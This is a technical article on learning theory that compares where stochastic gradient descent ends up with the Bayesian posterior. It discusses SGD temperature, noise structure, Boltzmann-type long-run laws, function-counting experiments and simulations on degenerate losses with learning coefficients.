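The value of $\lambda(w^*)$ depends on the loss around $w^*$, not on how $w^*$ was found. In the linear tests, the samplers measured randomly generated weights as readily as weights from SGD. *The Local Learning Coefficient* notes that the preference for low values of $\lambda$ is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, but suggests that it probably holds for SGD too.

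To show that SGD prefers degenerate solutions, we would also need to know which other solutions it could have reached and how often it reaches each. A low estimate at the endpoint could have other causes. For example, if almost all solutions near the starting point were equally degenerate, SGD would find a degenerate one even if it had no preference for them.

Changing the training procedure gives better evidence. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, batch sizes from 16 to 1,024, and momentum from 0 to 0.9, varying one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. Since they kept the sampler's settings fixed within each comparison, the differences probably reflect the solutions themselves. But the posterior for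 a fixed model and dataset does not depend on learning rate, batch size or momentum, so it cannot explain why these settings changed the degeneracy of the solutions that SGD reached.

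## How the noise in SGD changes its long-run distribution

The learning rate, batch size and momentum set the size of SGD's gradient noise. If that noise behaved like the Gaussian noise of Langevin dynamics, these settings would fix a temperature, and SGD would sample the Boltzmann distribution at that temperature. This happens near a bowl-shaped minimum if the steps are small and the noise is constant and equal in all directions, but real gradient noise is neither constant nor equal in all directions.

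### The temperature of SGD

Take a single weight with loss $\frac12hw^2$. Suppose that the gradients of single examples have variance $\sigma^2$ around their mean, whatever the value of $w$. The gradient on a batch of $B$ examples is then $hw+\xi$, where $\xi$ has variance $\sigma^2/B$, and one step of SGD is

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta h)\,w - \eta\,\xi.$$

In the long run, a step leaves the variance $V$ of the weight unchanged, so $V = (1-\eta h)^2V + \eta^2\sigma^2/B$. Solving for $V$ gives

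$$V = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{Bh(2-\eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2Bh} \quad\text{for small } \eta h.$$

The Boltzmann distribution $e^{-L/T}$ for this loss is a Gaussian of variance $T/h$. The two variances agree if

$$T = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $B = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, SGD's temperature is 0.0005, the same as that of a posterior for 2,000 examples. SGD's temperature doesn't change if the training set has 50,000 examples, whereas the posterior's falls as $1/n$. To match the ordinary posterior at that size, we would have to lower the learning rate to 0.004. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) multiplies the temperature by $1-B/n$ for batches that contain no example twice, since the noise must vanish when the batch is the whole dataset.

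Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, treat the case of $d$ weights. They assume that the noise is Gaussian, that its covariance $C/B$ does not depend on the weights, that the steps are small enough to approximate by continuous motion, and that the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction. The stationary distribution is then a Gaussian whose covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

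$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. This is a Boltzmann distribution in the loss only if $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. For any other $C$, no learning rate reproduces the posterior exactly. The learning rate that minimises the KL divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior is

$$\eta = \frac{2B}{n}\cdot\frac{d}{\operatorname{Tr} C},$$

which depends on the noise variance averaged over all directions. Suppose there are two directions, both along axes of the curvature, with noise variances of 1 and 0.01. At the best learning rate, SGD's variance is about twice the posterior's in the noisy direction and a fiftieth of it in the quiet one.

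Mandt and colleagues also show that if the algorithm multiplies each gradient by the matrix $\frac{2B}{n}C^{-1}$ instead of by a single learning rate, the stationary distribution is exactly the posterior, under the same assumptions. This matrix is too big to store for a large network. Momentum changes the scale of the distribution but not its shape. In the usual convention, a momentum of 0.9 multiplies the temperature by ten.

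The assumption of positive curvature rules out degenerate minima. In a direction with $h = 0$, constant noise would make the weight wander further and further away, and $V$ would be infinite.

### Large steps and noise that follows the curvature

The factor $2-\eta h$ is the same step-size correction as for Langevin dynamics. It again doubles the variance at $\eta h = 1$, where each step replaces the weight's previous position with fresh noise. For larger steps, the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other, and at $\eta h = 1.9$ the variance is 20 times the Boltzmann value.

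Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the corresponding matrix equation, which has an extra term $-\eta H\Sigma H$ on the left. Their derivation requires the noise to have a finite covariance, but not to be Gaussian. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) likewise obtains the continuous-time equation as the small-step limit of a discrete equation, which is valid when $\eta$ is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. With momentum $\mu$, the limit in Liu and colleagues' formula becomes $\eta h = 2(1+\mu)$. For $\mu = 0.9$, the correction at $\eta h = 1$ is then only 36%, though the temperature is ten times higher than without momentum.

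Gradient noise also tends to be stronger where the loss is steeper. If the loss is a log-loss and the model contains the true distribution, then $C$ and $H$ both equal the Fisher matrix at the best weights. Setting $\sigma^2 = h$ in the formula for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{\eta}{B(2-\eta h)}.$$

For small steps, this is $\eta/(2B)$ in every direction, whatever the curvature. The table compares the variances for $\eta = 0.01$ and $B = 100$.

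| Curvature $h$ | Boltzmann at $T = 0.00005$ | SGD, equal noise ($\sigma^2 = 1$) | SGD, noise equal to curvature ($\sigma^2 = h$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.000050 |
| 10 | 0.000005 | 0.0000053 | 0.000053 |
| 100 | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

In the last column, the steep directions have slightly more spread than the flat ones, whereas in a Boltzmann distribution they would have less. Liu and colleagues call the match between $C$ and $H$ a common but crude approximation.

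The noise in SGD also changes what the average loss measures. A direction with curvature $h$ and variance $V$ adds $\frac12hV$ to the average loss. Under the Boltzmann distribution, this is $T/2$ for every curved direction, so the total excess loss is $\lambda T$, and dividing by $T$ gives the learning coefficient $\lambda$. If the noise equals the curvature, each direction instead adds $\eta h/(4B)$, and the total is $\frac{\eta}{4B}\operatorname{Tr}H$. For example, two minima with 1,000 curved directions each have the same $\lambda = 500$, but if the curvature of one is ten times larger in every curved direction, SGD's excess loss there is also ten times larger. The loss fluctuations of an ordinary training run therefore cannot replace the separate sampling run that estimates $\lambda$.

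*Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, an online tutorial, compares long SGD runs with exact posteriors for two small models with 200 data points. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, it reports close agreement at the matching learning rate. By the formula above, the variance of the standard deviation parameter under SGD should still be about twice its posterior variance, a difference that is easy to miss in a contour plot.

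The other model is singular. It is a mixture of two normal distributions, with the mixing proportion and the shift between them unknown. The run's average position was (0.31, 0.20), closer to the posterior mean of (0.34, 0.24) than to the best fit at (0.49, 0.14). The tutorial concludes that the Gaussian theory overestimates the variances about tenfold, but its formula omits a factor of $\eta = 0.1$. With that factor, the theory predicts variances of 0.0004 and 0.0052 along the two main axes, close to the measured 0.0005 and 0.0045. But the predicted axes are still off by 58 degrees, and the theory cannot explain why the average position is away from the best fit.

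### Noise that varies with position

Now let the noise depend on the weight. In continuous time, with one weight,

$$dw = -L'(w)\,dt + \sqrt{2D(w)}\,dB,$$

where $D(w)$ is $\eta/(2B)$ times the variance of a single example's gradient at $w$. The flow of probability is $-L'p-(Dp)'$. In one dimension there is no way to circulate, so this flow must be zero in the long run, which gives $(Dp)' = -(L'/D)\,Dp$. Hence

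$$p(w) \propto \frac{1}{D(w)}\exp\left(-\int^w\frac{L'(u)}{D(u)}\,du\right).$$

If $D$ is a constant $T$, this is $e^{-L/T}$. If $D$ varies, the factor $1/D$ raises the probability of places where the noise is weak, and the exponential factor falls more slowly with increasing loss where the noise is strong.

With squared error, an example's gradient is its prediction error times the slope of the prediction, so the variance of the gradient tends to grow in proportion to the loss. Setting $D = cL$ turns the integral into $\frac1c\log L$, and

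$$p(w) \propto L(w)^{-(1+1/c)}.$$

*Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) argues that mean-square loss generically leads to heavy-tailed distributions of this sort, in which the logarithm of the loss replaces the loss. High barriers then matter much less. With $c = 0.1$ and a lowest loss of 0.01, the density where the loss is 1 is $10^{-22}$ times the density at the minimum. A Boltzmann distribution with the temperature measured at the minimum, 0.001, would give about $10^{-430}$. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) finds a power law for noise variance that grows quadratically with distance from the minimum. For a loss of $\frac12hw^2$ and $D = a+bw^2$, the formula gives $p \propto (a+bw^2)^{-1-h/(2b)}$, which has infinite variance if $b \ge h$.

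If the lowest loss is zero, the integral of the power law diverges at the minimum, and all the probability concentrates there. When the model fits every example exactly, every gradient is zero and the noise stops. This is common in networks large enough to fit all their training data.

Position-dependent noise can also choose between minima with the same loss. In the two-weight model, the gradient of every example is a multiple of $(w_2, w_1)$. An SGD step therefore has the form

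$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1-\eta g\,w_2, \qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2-\eta g\,w_1,$$

with the same random number $g$ in both. Squaring and subtracting gives

$$w_1^2-w_2^2 \;\leftarrow\; (1-\eta^2g^2)\,(w_1^2-w_2^2).$$

Steepest descent with very small steps keeps $w_1^2-w_2^2$ constant, but SGD shrinks it. Because the observed outputs are pure noise with variance 1, $g$ has variance of about $2/B$ even at a perfect fit. With fresh examples in every batch, $\eta = 0.01$ and $B = 10$, the difference shrinks by about 0.002% per step. A run that starts at $(1,0)$ comes within about 0.1 of the crossing after about 230,000 steps.

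Near the crossing, each step multiplies $w_1+w_2$ by $1-\eta g$ and $w_1-w_2$ by $1+\eta g$. Products of such random factors almost always shrink to zero, as in HaoChen and colleagues' random walk, so the long-run distribution is a point mass at the crossing. SGD ends there because the noise vanishes at that point. The volume around the crossing also makes the posterior concentrate there, but much more weakly.

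On a fixed dataset, the best-fitting value of $w_1w_2$ is not exactly zero, and SGD collapses onto the crossing only if the absolute value of that best fit is below $\eta/(2B)$. With the settings above, this threshold is 0.0005. The best-fitting value for a dataset of a million examples is typically about 0.0007 in absolute value, which is above the threshold. So whether SGD ends at the most degenerate point can depend on the batch size.

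The pull towards the crossing comes from fluctuations, not the slope of the population loss, like the forces that physicists call entropic. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes related results for larger models. Feng Chen, Daniel Kunin and others found that gradient noise pulls weights towards zero, so that neurons vanish or become redundant. In 2025, Sadrtdinov and others modelled the end state of SGD as a competition between energy and entropy, as in a free energy.

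### Currents that never stop

With several weights, probability can flow in circles while the density stays constant. Suppose $L = \frac12(w_1^2+3w_2^2)$, and the noise has the same strength $T$ in both weights with a correlation of $\frac12$. Mandt and colleagues' equation gives the same variances as the Boltzmann distribution, $T$ and $T/3$, but a covariance of $T/4$ instead of zero. The downhill flow and the spreading due to noise do not cancel at each point, so probability circulates steadily along the contours of the density and detailed balance fails. Physicists call this a non-equilibrium steady state.

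In this example, one circuit takes about 13 units of time, or $13/\eta$ steps, while the pull towards the minimum acts within about one unit. A single run therefore looks like random jitter, and the circulation appears only in averages.

Chaudhari and Soatto study such currents for general noise. They define an effective potential $\Phi$ so that the stationary density is $e^{-\Phi/T}$, where $T = \eta/(2B)$ does not include the noise covariance. They show that $\Phi$ equals the loss only if the noise is constant and equal in all directions. Otherwise the most probable weights need not be minima of the loss. Their theory assumes that the current has no sources or sinks. Noise of unequal strength does not always produce a current, although they write that it does. If the noise is independent along the axes of a quadratic loss, each weight settles into its own Gaussian and no current flows.

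Chaudhari and Soatto then measured the noise in three small image classifiers. Only between 0.3% and 2% of the directions in weight space had noise above numerical precision. The noise spectrum hardly changed from 20% of the way through training to the end. This does not fit the argument that noise is proportional to the loss, although that argument was about squared error. To look for currents, they trained a small network for 100,000 passes over the data. The movements of its weights had slow periodic components, and the weights remained correlated over long times. They take this as evidence that the weights move in loops, but slow wandering along nearly flat directions would also produce long correlations.

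### A Boltzmann law with different energies

These results describe one minimum at a time or rely on a continuous-time approximation. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, compare separate minima directly for SGD with a constant learning rate. They study how often a very long run is near each connected set of critical points, where the gradient is zero.

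They assign a cost to every path through weight space. Following the gradient downhill costs nothing, and any departure from it costs more the weaker the noise is. For Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, a path $\gamma$ has cost

$$\int\frac{\lVert\dot\gamma+\nabla L(\gamma)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\,dt,$$

and SGD follows it with a probability of roughly $e^{-\text{cost}/\eta}$. Retracing a descent uphill costs $2/\sigma^2$ times the rise in loss. With two minima, the energy of each is the cost of the cheapest path into it from the other. With more critical sets, it is the smallest total cost of a tree of moves that connects all the others to it. The probability of being near set $i$ is then approximately proportional to

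$$e^{-E_i/\eta}.$$

This is a Boltzmann law with the learning rate as temperature. For the Gaussian noise above, $E_i$ is $2L_i/\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so the temperature for the loss is again $\eta\sigma^2/2$. Here $\sigma^2$ includes the effect of batch size.

If the noise varies between valleys, a valley with higher loss can be more probable than one with lower loss. Suppose one valley has a loss of 0.1 and noise variance 1, another has a loss of 0.2 and noise variance 0.5, and the barrier between them is at a loss of 1. After scaling by the noise, the effective barrier to leaving is $2\times0.9/1 = 1.8$ for the lower-loss valley and $2\times0.8/0.5 = 3.2$ for the higher-loss one. The higher-loss valley is therefore more probable by a factor of $e^{1.4/\eta}$, or about 1.2 million at $\eta = 0.1$.

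Azizian and colleagues also treat noise proportional to the loss, which they say *Power-law escape rate of SGD* reports in experiments with deep networks. Their bound for that case involves the logarithm of the loss divided by the curvature, so a minimum's flatness matters more than its depth. Whatever the noise model, every saddle point and local maximum is exponentially less likely in the long run than some local minimum.

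The theorem requires noise in every direction at every point, so it does not cover networks that fit all their data exactly or the low-rank noise that Chaudhari and Soatto measured. It also limits how fast the gradient can change, a condition that the two-weight model violates. Finally, it determines only the part of the log-probability that grows like $1/\eta$. The learning coefficient enters a Boltzmann distribution through a factor $T^\lambda$, whose logarithm grows only like $\log(1/\eta)$. The theorem therefore does not rank minima that have the same energy but different degeneracy, which is the comparison that singular learning theory uses $\lambda$ to make.

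### Deep linear networks with and without label noise

Corlouer and colleagues study a degenerate model for which they can write the noise down exactly. A linear network with $N$ layers learns a target matrix from fresh random inputs. For each singular direction of the target, the network has an amplitude $a$ that training moves from near zero towards the target's singular value $s$. Under the common assumptions that the layers are balanced and that the network's directions line up with the target's, each amplitude evolves separately, with noise

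$$D(a) = \frac{\eta N^2}{2B}\,\bigl(2(s-a)^2+\sigma_q^2\bigr)\,a^{4(N-1)/N}.$$

The term $2(s-a)^2$ comes from the remaining error, and $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. If this noise is weak, $D$ peaks shortly before the network finishes learning the direction.

Without label noise, $D$ vanishes at $a = s$ in proportion to the squared error, and the long-run distribution is a point mass at $s$, as in the one-dimensional case with zero minimum loss. With label noise, it is approximately Gaussian around a value slightly above $s$, with variance

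$$\frac{\eta N\sigma_q^2}{2B}\,s^{2(N-1)/N}.$$

Corlouer and colleagues describe this distribution as approximately Boltzmann. Each amplitude contributes $\frac12(a-s)^2$ to the loss, so its variance is also its temperature. In a two-layer network that temperature is $\eta\sigma_q^2s/B$, which is four times higher for $s = 4$ than for $s = 1$. The distribution therefore has the Boltzmann form for each amplitude separately, but no single temperature describes the whole network, because label noise makes the gradient noise proportional to the curvature.

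In experiments by Corlouer and colleagues, the layers were not perfectly balanced or aligned, but the largest amplitude still ended almost exactly at its target value without label noise and had a roughly Gaussian spread with label noise. A simulation with noise equal in all directions gave a wider spread than SGD. They suspect that SGD would eventually collapse to a point even with label noise, which their stationary formula does not predict. The formula also covers only the function that the network computes, so it does not rank the many different weight matrices that multiply to the same target.

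### Language models, Adam and changing learning rates

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, apply a Boltzmann law to language models. Their theory multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix and assumes that the noise covariance matches it, which amounts to Mandt and colleagues' condition for exact sampling. The probability of ending in a given basin is then proportional to $e^{-F/\tau}$, with

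$$F = L+\frac{\tau}{2}\log\det H, \qquad \tau \propto \frac{\eta}{B}.$$

This is the free energy of a regular model with $\tau$ in place of $1/n$, so it fails at degenerate minima.

They trained transformers with 93 million and 170 million weights. After the same number of steps, runs with larger batches reached lower loss, and runs with smaller batches ended in wider basins. In another experiment, they changed the settings after 10 billion tokens. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, and dividing the learning rate by four while multiplying the batch size by four gave nearly identical loss curves. Dividing only the learning rate by four gave a different curve. This is good evidence that $\eta/B$ controls the loss late in training, but weak evidence for the Boltzmann form. The three matching schedules also cover the same amount of continuous time per token, so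 any continuous-time theory with noise proportional to $\eta/B$ would predict the match.

These runs used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by the root mean square $\sqrt v$ of its recent values. Ignoring momentum, the effective learning rate is $\eta/\sqrt v$, and for a loss of $\frac12hw^2$ the balance of variances becomes

$$2hV = \eta\sqrt v.$$

If constant noise dominates the gradient, $v = \sigma^2/B$ and the temperature is $\eta\sigma/(2\sqrt B)$. If the noise variance is $c$ times the mean square of the true gradient, then $V = \eta^2(1+c)/4$, whatever the curvature. Liu and colleagues list the same expression for Adam. Neither case gives a single temperature for all directions unless the noise is equal in every direction. The first case also implies that making the batch 16 times larger should have the same effect as making the learning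 rate four times smaller, but Zhou and colleagues did not find this. Perhaps noise no longer dominates the gradient in batches of half a million tokens or more.

Most training runs also lower the learning rate over time, so there is no single stationary distribution to reach. The spread within a basin can shrink along with the temperature, but halving the learning rate squares the exponential factor in Kramers' law, so crossings between basins become much rarer. The share of runs in each separated basin therefore stops changing early, at a higher temperature than the one that sets the final spread within each basin. Ozgul and colleagues prove a speed-up for decreasing schedules, but they assume noise equal in all directions, and their step from Langevin dynamics to SGD needs a further assumption.

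Under standard conditions, if the learning rate falls to zero slowly enough, SGD settles with probability one in a single connected set of critical points. Which set it reaches depends on the starting weights and on chance events early in the run. Azizian and colleagues know of no result that gives the probability of reaching each set.

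## Experiments comparing where SGD ends with the Bayesian posterior

One can also train a network many times and compare how often each outcome occurs with its probability under a posterior. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the strongest hypothesis, that training draws a sample from the Bayesian posterior, likely false for real networks. It considers a weaker version more realistic, in which the optimiser selects low-loss weights in a reasonably fair way relative to the prior, so solutions that fill more of weight space come up more often.

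The result of such a comparison depends on whether it measures functions or weights. In the two-weight model, every minimum computes the same function, so SGD and the posterior could have identical distributions over functions but different distributions over weights. The result also depends on whether the comparison covers all of weight space or only the neighbourhood of solutions that SGD has already found.

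### Counting functions

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared functions over the whole of weight space. Their main experiments used networks that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on 10,000 images and recorded its labels on 100 test images. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same 100 labels, even if their weights differed. There are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, possible labellings, and a network this large could produce any of them while fitting all the training images.

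They trained the network a million times from fresh random weights, with squared error, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 32. Each run stopped after the first pass in which the network classified every training image correctly. They estimated the probability of a labelling under SGD as the fraction of runs that produced it.

The matching posterior can be sampled by drawing weights from the distribution that training starts from, discarding every draw that misclassifies a training image, and recording the test labels that the remaining draws predict. These weights follow the Boltzmann distribution with the number of training errors as the loss and $\beta$ taken to infinity. This procedure is infeasible with 10,000 training images, because almost no random network classifies them all correctly. Mingard and colleagues therefore replaced the network with an infinitely wide one, whose posterior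 has a formula.

### The Gaussian-process approximation

The output of a wide network with random weights is a sum of many small contributions, one from each neuron in the last hidden layer. As the width grows, the distribution of this sum approaches a Gaussian, and the outputs on several inputs become jointly Gaussian. Their covariance $k(x,x')$ depends on the architecture, and one can calculate it layer by layer. A random function with jointly Gaussian outputs is called a Gaussian process, and here it serves as the prior over functions.

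Let $K$ be the matrix of covariances between training inputs, $K_*$ the covariances between test and training inputs, and $K_{**}$ those between test inputs. If $y$ contains the training labels, coded as $\pm1$, and the likelihood assumes Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then the test outputs have a Gaussian posterior with

$$\text{mean} = K_*(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y, \qquad \text{covariance} = K_{**}-K_*(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K_*^{\top}.$$

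Each draw from this Gaussian is a list of 100 numbers whose signs give a labelling. Mingard and colleagues took a million draws with $\sigma^2 = 0.002$, which corresponds to $\beta = 500$ when the loss is half the squared error.

No such formula exists for cross-entropy, so they used a further approximation, expectation propagation, which replaces the true posterior with a fitted Gaussian. This tends to underestimate probabilities, so for most of these comparisons they multiplied the results by a constant to bring the total close to one. The constant was 3.6 for the digits but 115,000 for a network that classified film reviews, so only the relative probabilities carry much information there.

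Mingard and colleagues checked the approximation on a problem small enough to sample directly. They took a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, drew its weights at random ten billion times, and kept the draws that matched a target function on 32 of the 128 possible inputs. For all seven targets they tried, SGD's probability of finding a given function was of a similar order of magnitude to the sampled probability. With cross-entropy loss, SGD found the most likely functions about twice as often as posterior sampling did. The check covers only fairly simple targets, because too few draws would have matched a function that random weights rarely produce.

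### How close the two distributions are

On the digits, SGD and the Gaussian process had 913 functions in common. These functions held 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method. The two methods' probabilities for a shared function usually agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

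A factor of ten is small compared with the range of possible values, since the average labelling has a posterior probability of about $10^{-30}$. But the 913 functions do not provide 913 independent confirmations, because Mingard and colleagues found that, under both methods, errors on different test images are almost independent. The probability of a labelling is therefore close to a product of 100 error rates, one per image, and a few hard images dominate that product. The close match mainly shows that SGD and the posterior have similar error rates on each image. This is still informative, because two methods with the same accuracy could have failed on different images.

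The match was weaker on some other tasks. For the film reviews, with squared error and only 2,200 training runs, the common functions accounted for 77% of the optimiser's probability and 54% of the posterior's. Theory also supplies a formula for gradient descent with infinitely small steps on an infinitely wide network. On the digits, this version of gradient descent missed functions that made up about a third of SGD's probability.

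### What "almost" covers

The paper's full title is "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost". The posterior does not depend on the optimiser's settings, so any effect those settings have on where SGD ends is a departure from the posterior. The table gives average test errors on the digits for networks trained with cross-entropy.

| Optimiser | Batch size | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
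| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

The highest error is 2.6 times the lowest. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects, which is accurate on a scale of thirty orders of magnitude. They argue that the posterior explains why large networks generalise at all, while the optimiser's settings explain the last percent or so. By contrast, Pascanu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of optimiser changes the kind of solution training finds, much as a change of architecture does. The two positions are compatible if the functions with high posterior probability still differ in ways that matter to users.

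The agreement is much weaker when the posterior is less concentrated. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels and used 50 test images, the average error was 13.4% for the optimiser and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The optimiser still found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but 76% of its probability was on functions that never appeared in the Bayesian sample. With clean labels but only 1,000 training images, about 60% of Adagrad's probability was on such functions.

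This pattern fits the explanation Mingard and colleagues propose. Each function has a volume of weights that compute it and a basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. If the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the sizes of the basins probably roughly track them whatever the details of the optimiser, but those details determine which functions training favours when the volumes are similar. The argument doesn't need SGD to reach a stationary distribution, which matters because the runs stopped as soon as they fitted the training set. Mingard and colleagues compare training to evolution, which often finds the structures encoded by the most genotypes simply because it encounters them first.

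The experiment gives good evidence about which functions SGD finds on small image tasks with plenty of clean data, but almost none about the learning coefficient $\lambda$. The Gaussian process describes a network of infinite width and averages over all weights that give the same outputs, so neither $\lambda$ nor any particular minimum appears in the calculation. If SGD favored the more degenerate weights among those that compute the same function, every count would be unchanged.

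### Escape from a regular minimum

Testing such a preference requires losses whose degeneracy we know exactly. Let the model be $f(x) = Q(w)\,x$, where $Q$ is a polynomial in one or two weights, the inputs are standard Gaussian, and the outputs are pure noise. With mean squared error, the excess loss is $K = Q(w)^2$. At every minimum the model is the zero function, so SGD and the posterior can differ only in their weights. Simulations of SGD on four such losses, with $\eta = 0.01$ and $B = 20$, agree with the posterior on some and disagree on others.

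The first loss is the one-weight example from before with its minima further apart:

$$K = (w+w_0)^2(w-w_0)^4, \qquad w_0 = 1.8.$$

The minimum at $-1.8$ is regular, with $\lambda = 1/2$, and the one at $1.8$ is degenerate, with $\lambda = 1/4$. Ten thousand runs started at random points between the two minima. The share of runs in the regular well fell exponentially, and after 500 steps, when each run had seen $n = 10{,}000$ examples, almost all of them were near the degenerate minimum. With a flat prior and the same $n$, the posterior also favours the degenerate minimum, by a factor of about $7.0\,n^{1/4} = 70$.

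The agreement has little to do with the posterior, however. The curvature at the regular minimum is $2\times3.6^4$, or about 336, so $\eta h$ is 3.4, well above the limit of 2 beyond which SGD diverges on a quadratic loss. The runs left the regular well because the learning rate was too high for it. (With a factor of ½ in the loss, the product would be 1.7, still far too large for a continuous-time description.)

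Further simulations with different settings fit this reading. Runs escaped only if the learning rate was above about 0.007 and $w_0$ above about 1.6. At a learning rate of 0.01, $\eta h$ reaches 2 at $w_0 = 1.58$. The batch size, which sets the noise, had only a small effect. Moving the minima apart made escape easier despite raising the barrier between them, because it also sharpens the regular minimum.

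With a much lower learning rate, SGD could not leave. Every example's gradient is a multiple of $Q'(w)$, which is zero at the top of the barrier, $w = -w_0/3$. Both the slope and the noise vanish there, so in the limit of small steps a run can approach the top but never reach it. Langevin noise has the same strength everywhere and would eventually carry a run across. The posterior puts more probability near the degenerate minimum in both cases.

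### Two degenerate wells

In the second loss, both minima are degenerate:

$$K = (w-w_0)^6(w+w_0)^4.$$

The learning coefficient is $1/6$ at $w_0$ and $1/4$ at $-w_0$. In the simulations, no run moved from the less degenerate well at $-w_0$ to the one at $w_0$, with or without momentum. Neither minimum has any curvature, so the learning rate cannot make a run unstable there, and the gradient noise disappears as the run settles.

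Each run therefore ends in the well where it starts. The barrier's top is at $-w_0/5$, so if runs start uniformly between the minima, 60% end in the more degenerate well. This happens because its basin is wider, and the share stays at 60% however many examples the runs see. The posterior's share grows, but very slowly. For $w_0 = 1$ and a flat prior, the ratio of the two wells' probabilities is

$$\frac{2\,\Gamma(7/6)\,(16n)^{-1/6}}{2\,\Gamma(5/4)\,(64n)^{-1/4}} \approx 1.8\,n^{1/12},$$

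which puts 80% of the probability in the more degenerate well at 10,000 examples and 95% at $10^{12}$. The difference between SGD and the posterior is real, but for datasets of ordinary size it is 60% against 80%, not 60% against 100%.

Degeneracy also slows the approach to a minimum. Under gradient descent from $w = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.01, 5,000 steps reduce $w$ to about 0.05 for the loss $w^4$ and to about 0.17 for $w^6$. For $w^2$, $w$ is zero to more than 40 decimal places. Where runs are after a fixed number of steps therefore depends both on which minimum they are approaching and on how fast they approach it.

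### A line of minima with a more singular point

In two dimensions, a run can move between minima of different degeneracy without crossing a barrier. Consider the losses

$$K_1 = (w_1^2+w_2^2)^2\,w_1^2, \qquad K_2 = (w_1^2+w_2^2)^2\,w_1^4.$$

Both are zero exactly on the line $w_1 = 0$, and both are flattest at the origin. To find what the posterior prefers, write $w_1 = r\cos\theta$ and $w_2 = r\sin\theta$. The area element is $r\,dr\,d\theta$, and the losses become monomials in $r$ and $\cos\theta$:

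$$K_1 = r^6\cos^2\theta, \qquad K_2 = r^8\cos^4\theta.$$

The rule for monomials now applies, with one ratio for $r$ and one for the angle at which $\cos\theta = 0$. For $K_1$ the ratios are $2/6$ and $1/2$. The learning coefficient is therefore $1/3$ at the origin and $1/2$ on the rest of the line. For $K_2$ the ratios are $2/8$ and $1/4$, which are equal. The learning coefficient is $1/4$ everywhere on the line, including the origin, and only the multiplicity differs: $m = 2$ at the origin and $m = 1$ elsewhere. (The write-up of these simulations defines $\lambda$ without the usual factor of ½, so values for simple powers come out twice as large there.)

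The posterior concentrates much more slowly for $K_2$ as a result. Suppose that the prior is flat on the disk of radius 1. Integrating the Boltzmann factor over the disk gives the probability of being more than 0.5 from the origin:

$$P_1 \approx \frac{0.545\,n^{-1/6}}{1-0.545\,n^{-1/6}}, \qquad P_2 \approx \frac{8\log 2}{\log n+7.0}.$$

| $n$ | $K_1$: probability beyond 0.5 | $K_2$: probability beyond 0.5 |
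|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 13% | 34% |
| $10^6$ | 5.8% | 27% |
| $10^8$ | 2.6% | 22% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.5% | 16% |

In the simulations, 1,000 runs started at random points along the line and took 5,000 steps each. For $K_1$, they drifted towards the origin and slowed as they approached, without reaching it. For $K_2$, their distance from the origin stayed constant.

The gradient of each example is proportional to the vector of slopes of $Q$. For $K_1$, $Q = w_1(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, and on the line its slope across the line is $w_2^2$. Gradient noise therefore keeps pushing a run off the line, to a typical distance of $\sqrt{\eta/B}$, where the loss slopes gently towards the origin. Averaging over this jitter gives a mean change in $w_2$ of

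$$-\frac{4\eta^2}{B}\,w_2^3 \quad\text{per step.}$$

At $\eta = 0.01$ and $B = 20$, a run that starts at $w_2 = 2$ is near 1.5 after 5,000 steps. A run that starts at 1 has moved only to 0.91 by then, and takes about 75,000 steps to reach 0.5. The direction of movement agrees with the posterior, but the speed depends on the learning rate and batch size, and the simulated runs were still far from a final distribution.

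For $K_2$, the gradient of $Q = w_1^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ is zero everywhere on the line $w_1 = 0$, and so is every example's gradient. A run that starts on the line therefore cannot move, and for a run that approaches from the side, the gradient noise shrinks to zero as it reaches the line. The final spread of SGD runs along the line therefore comes from their starting points.

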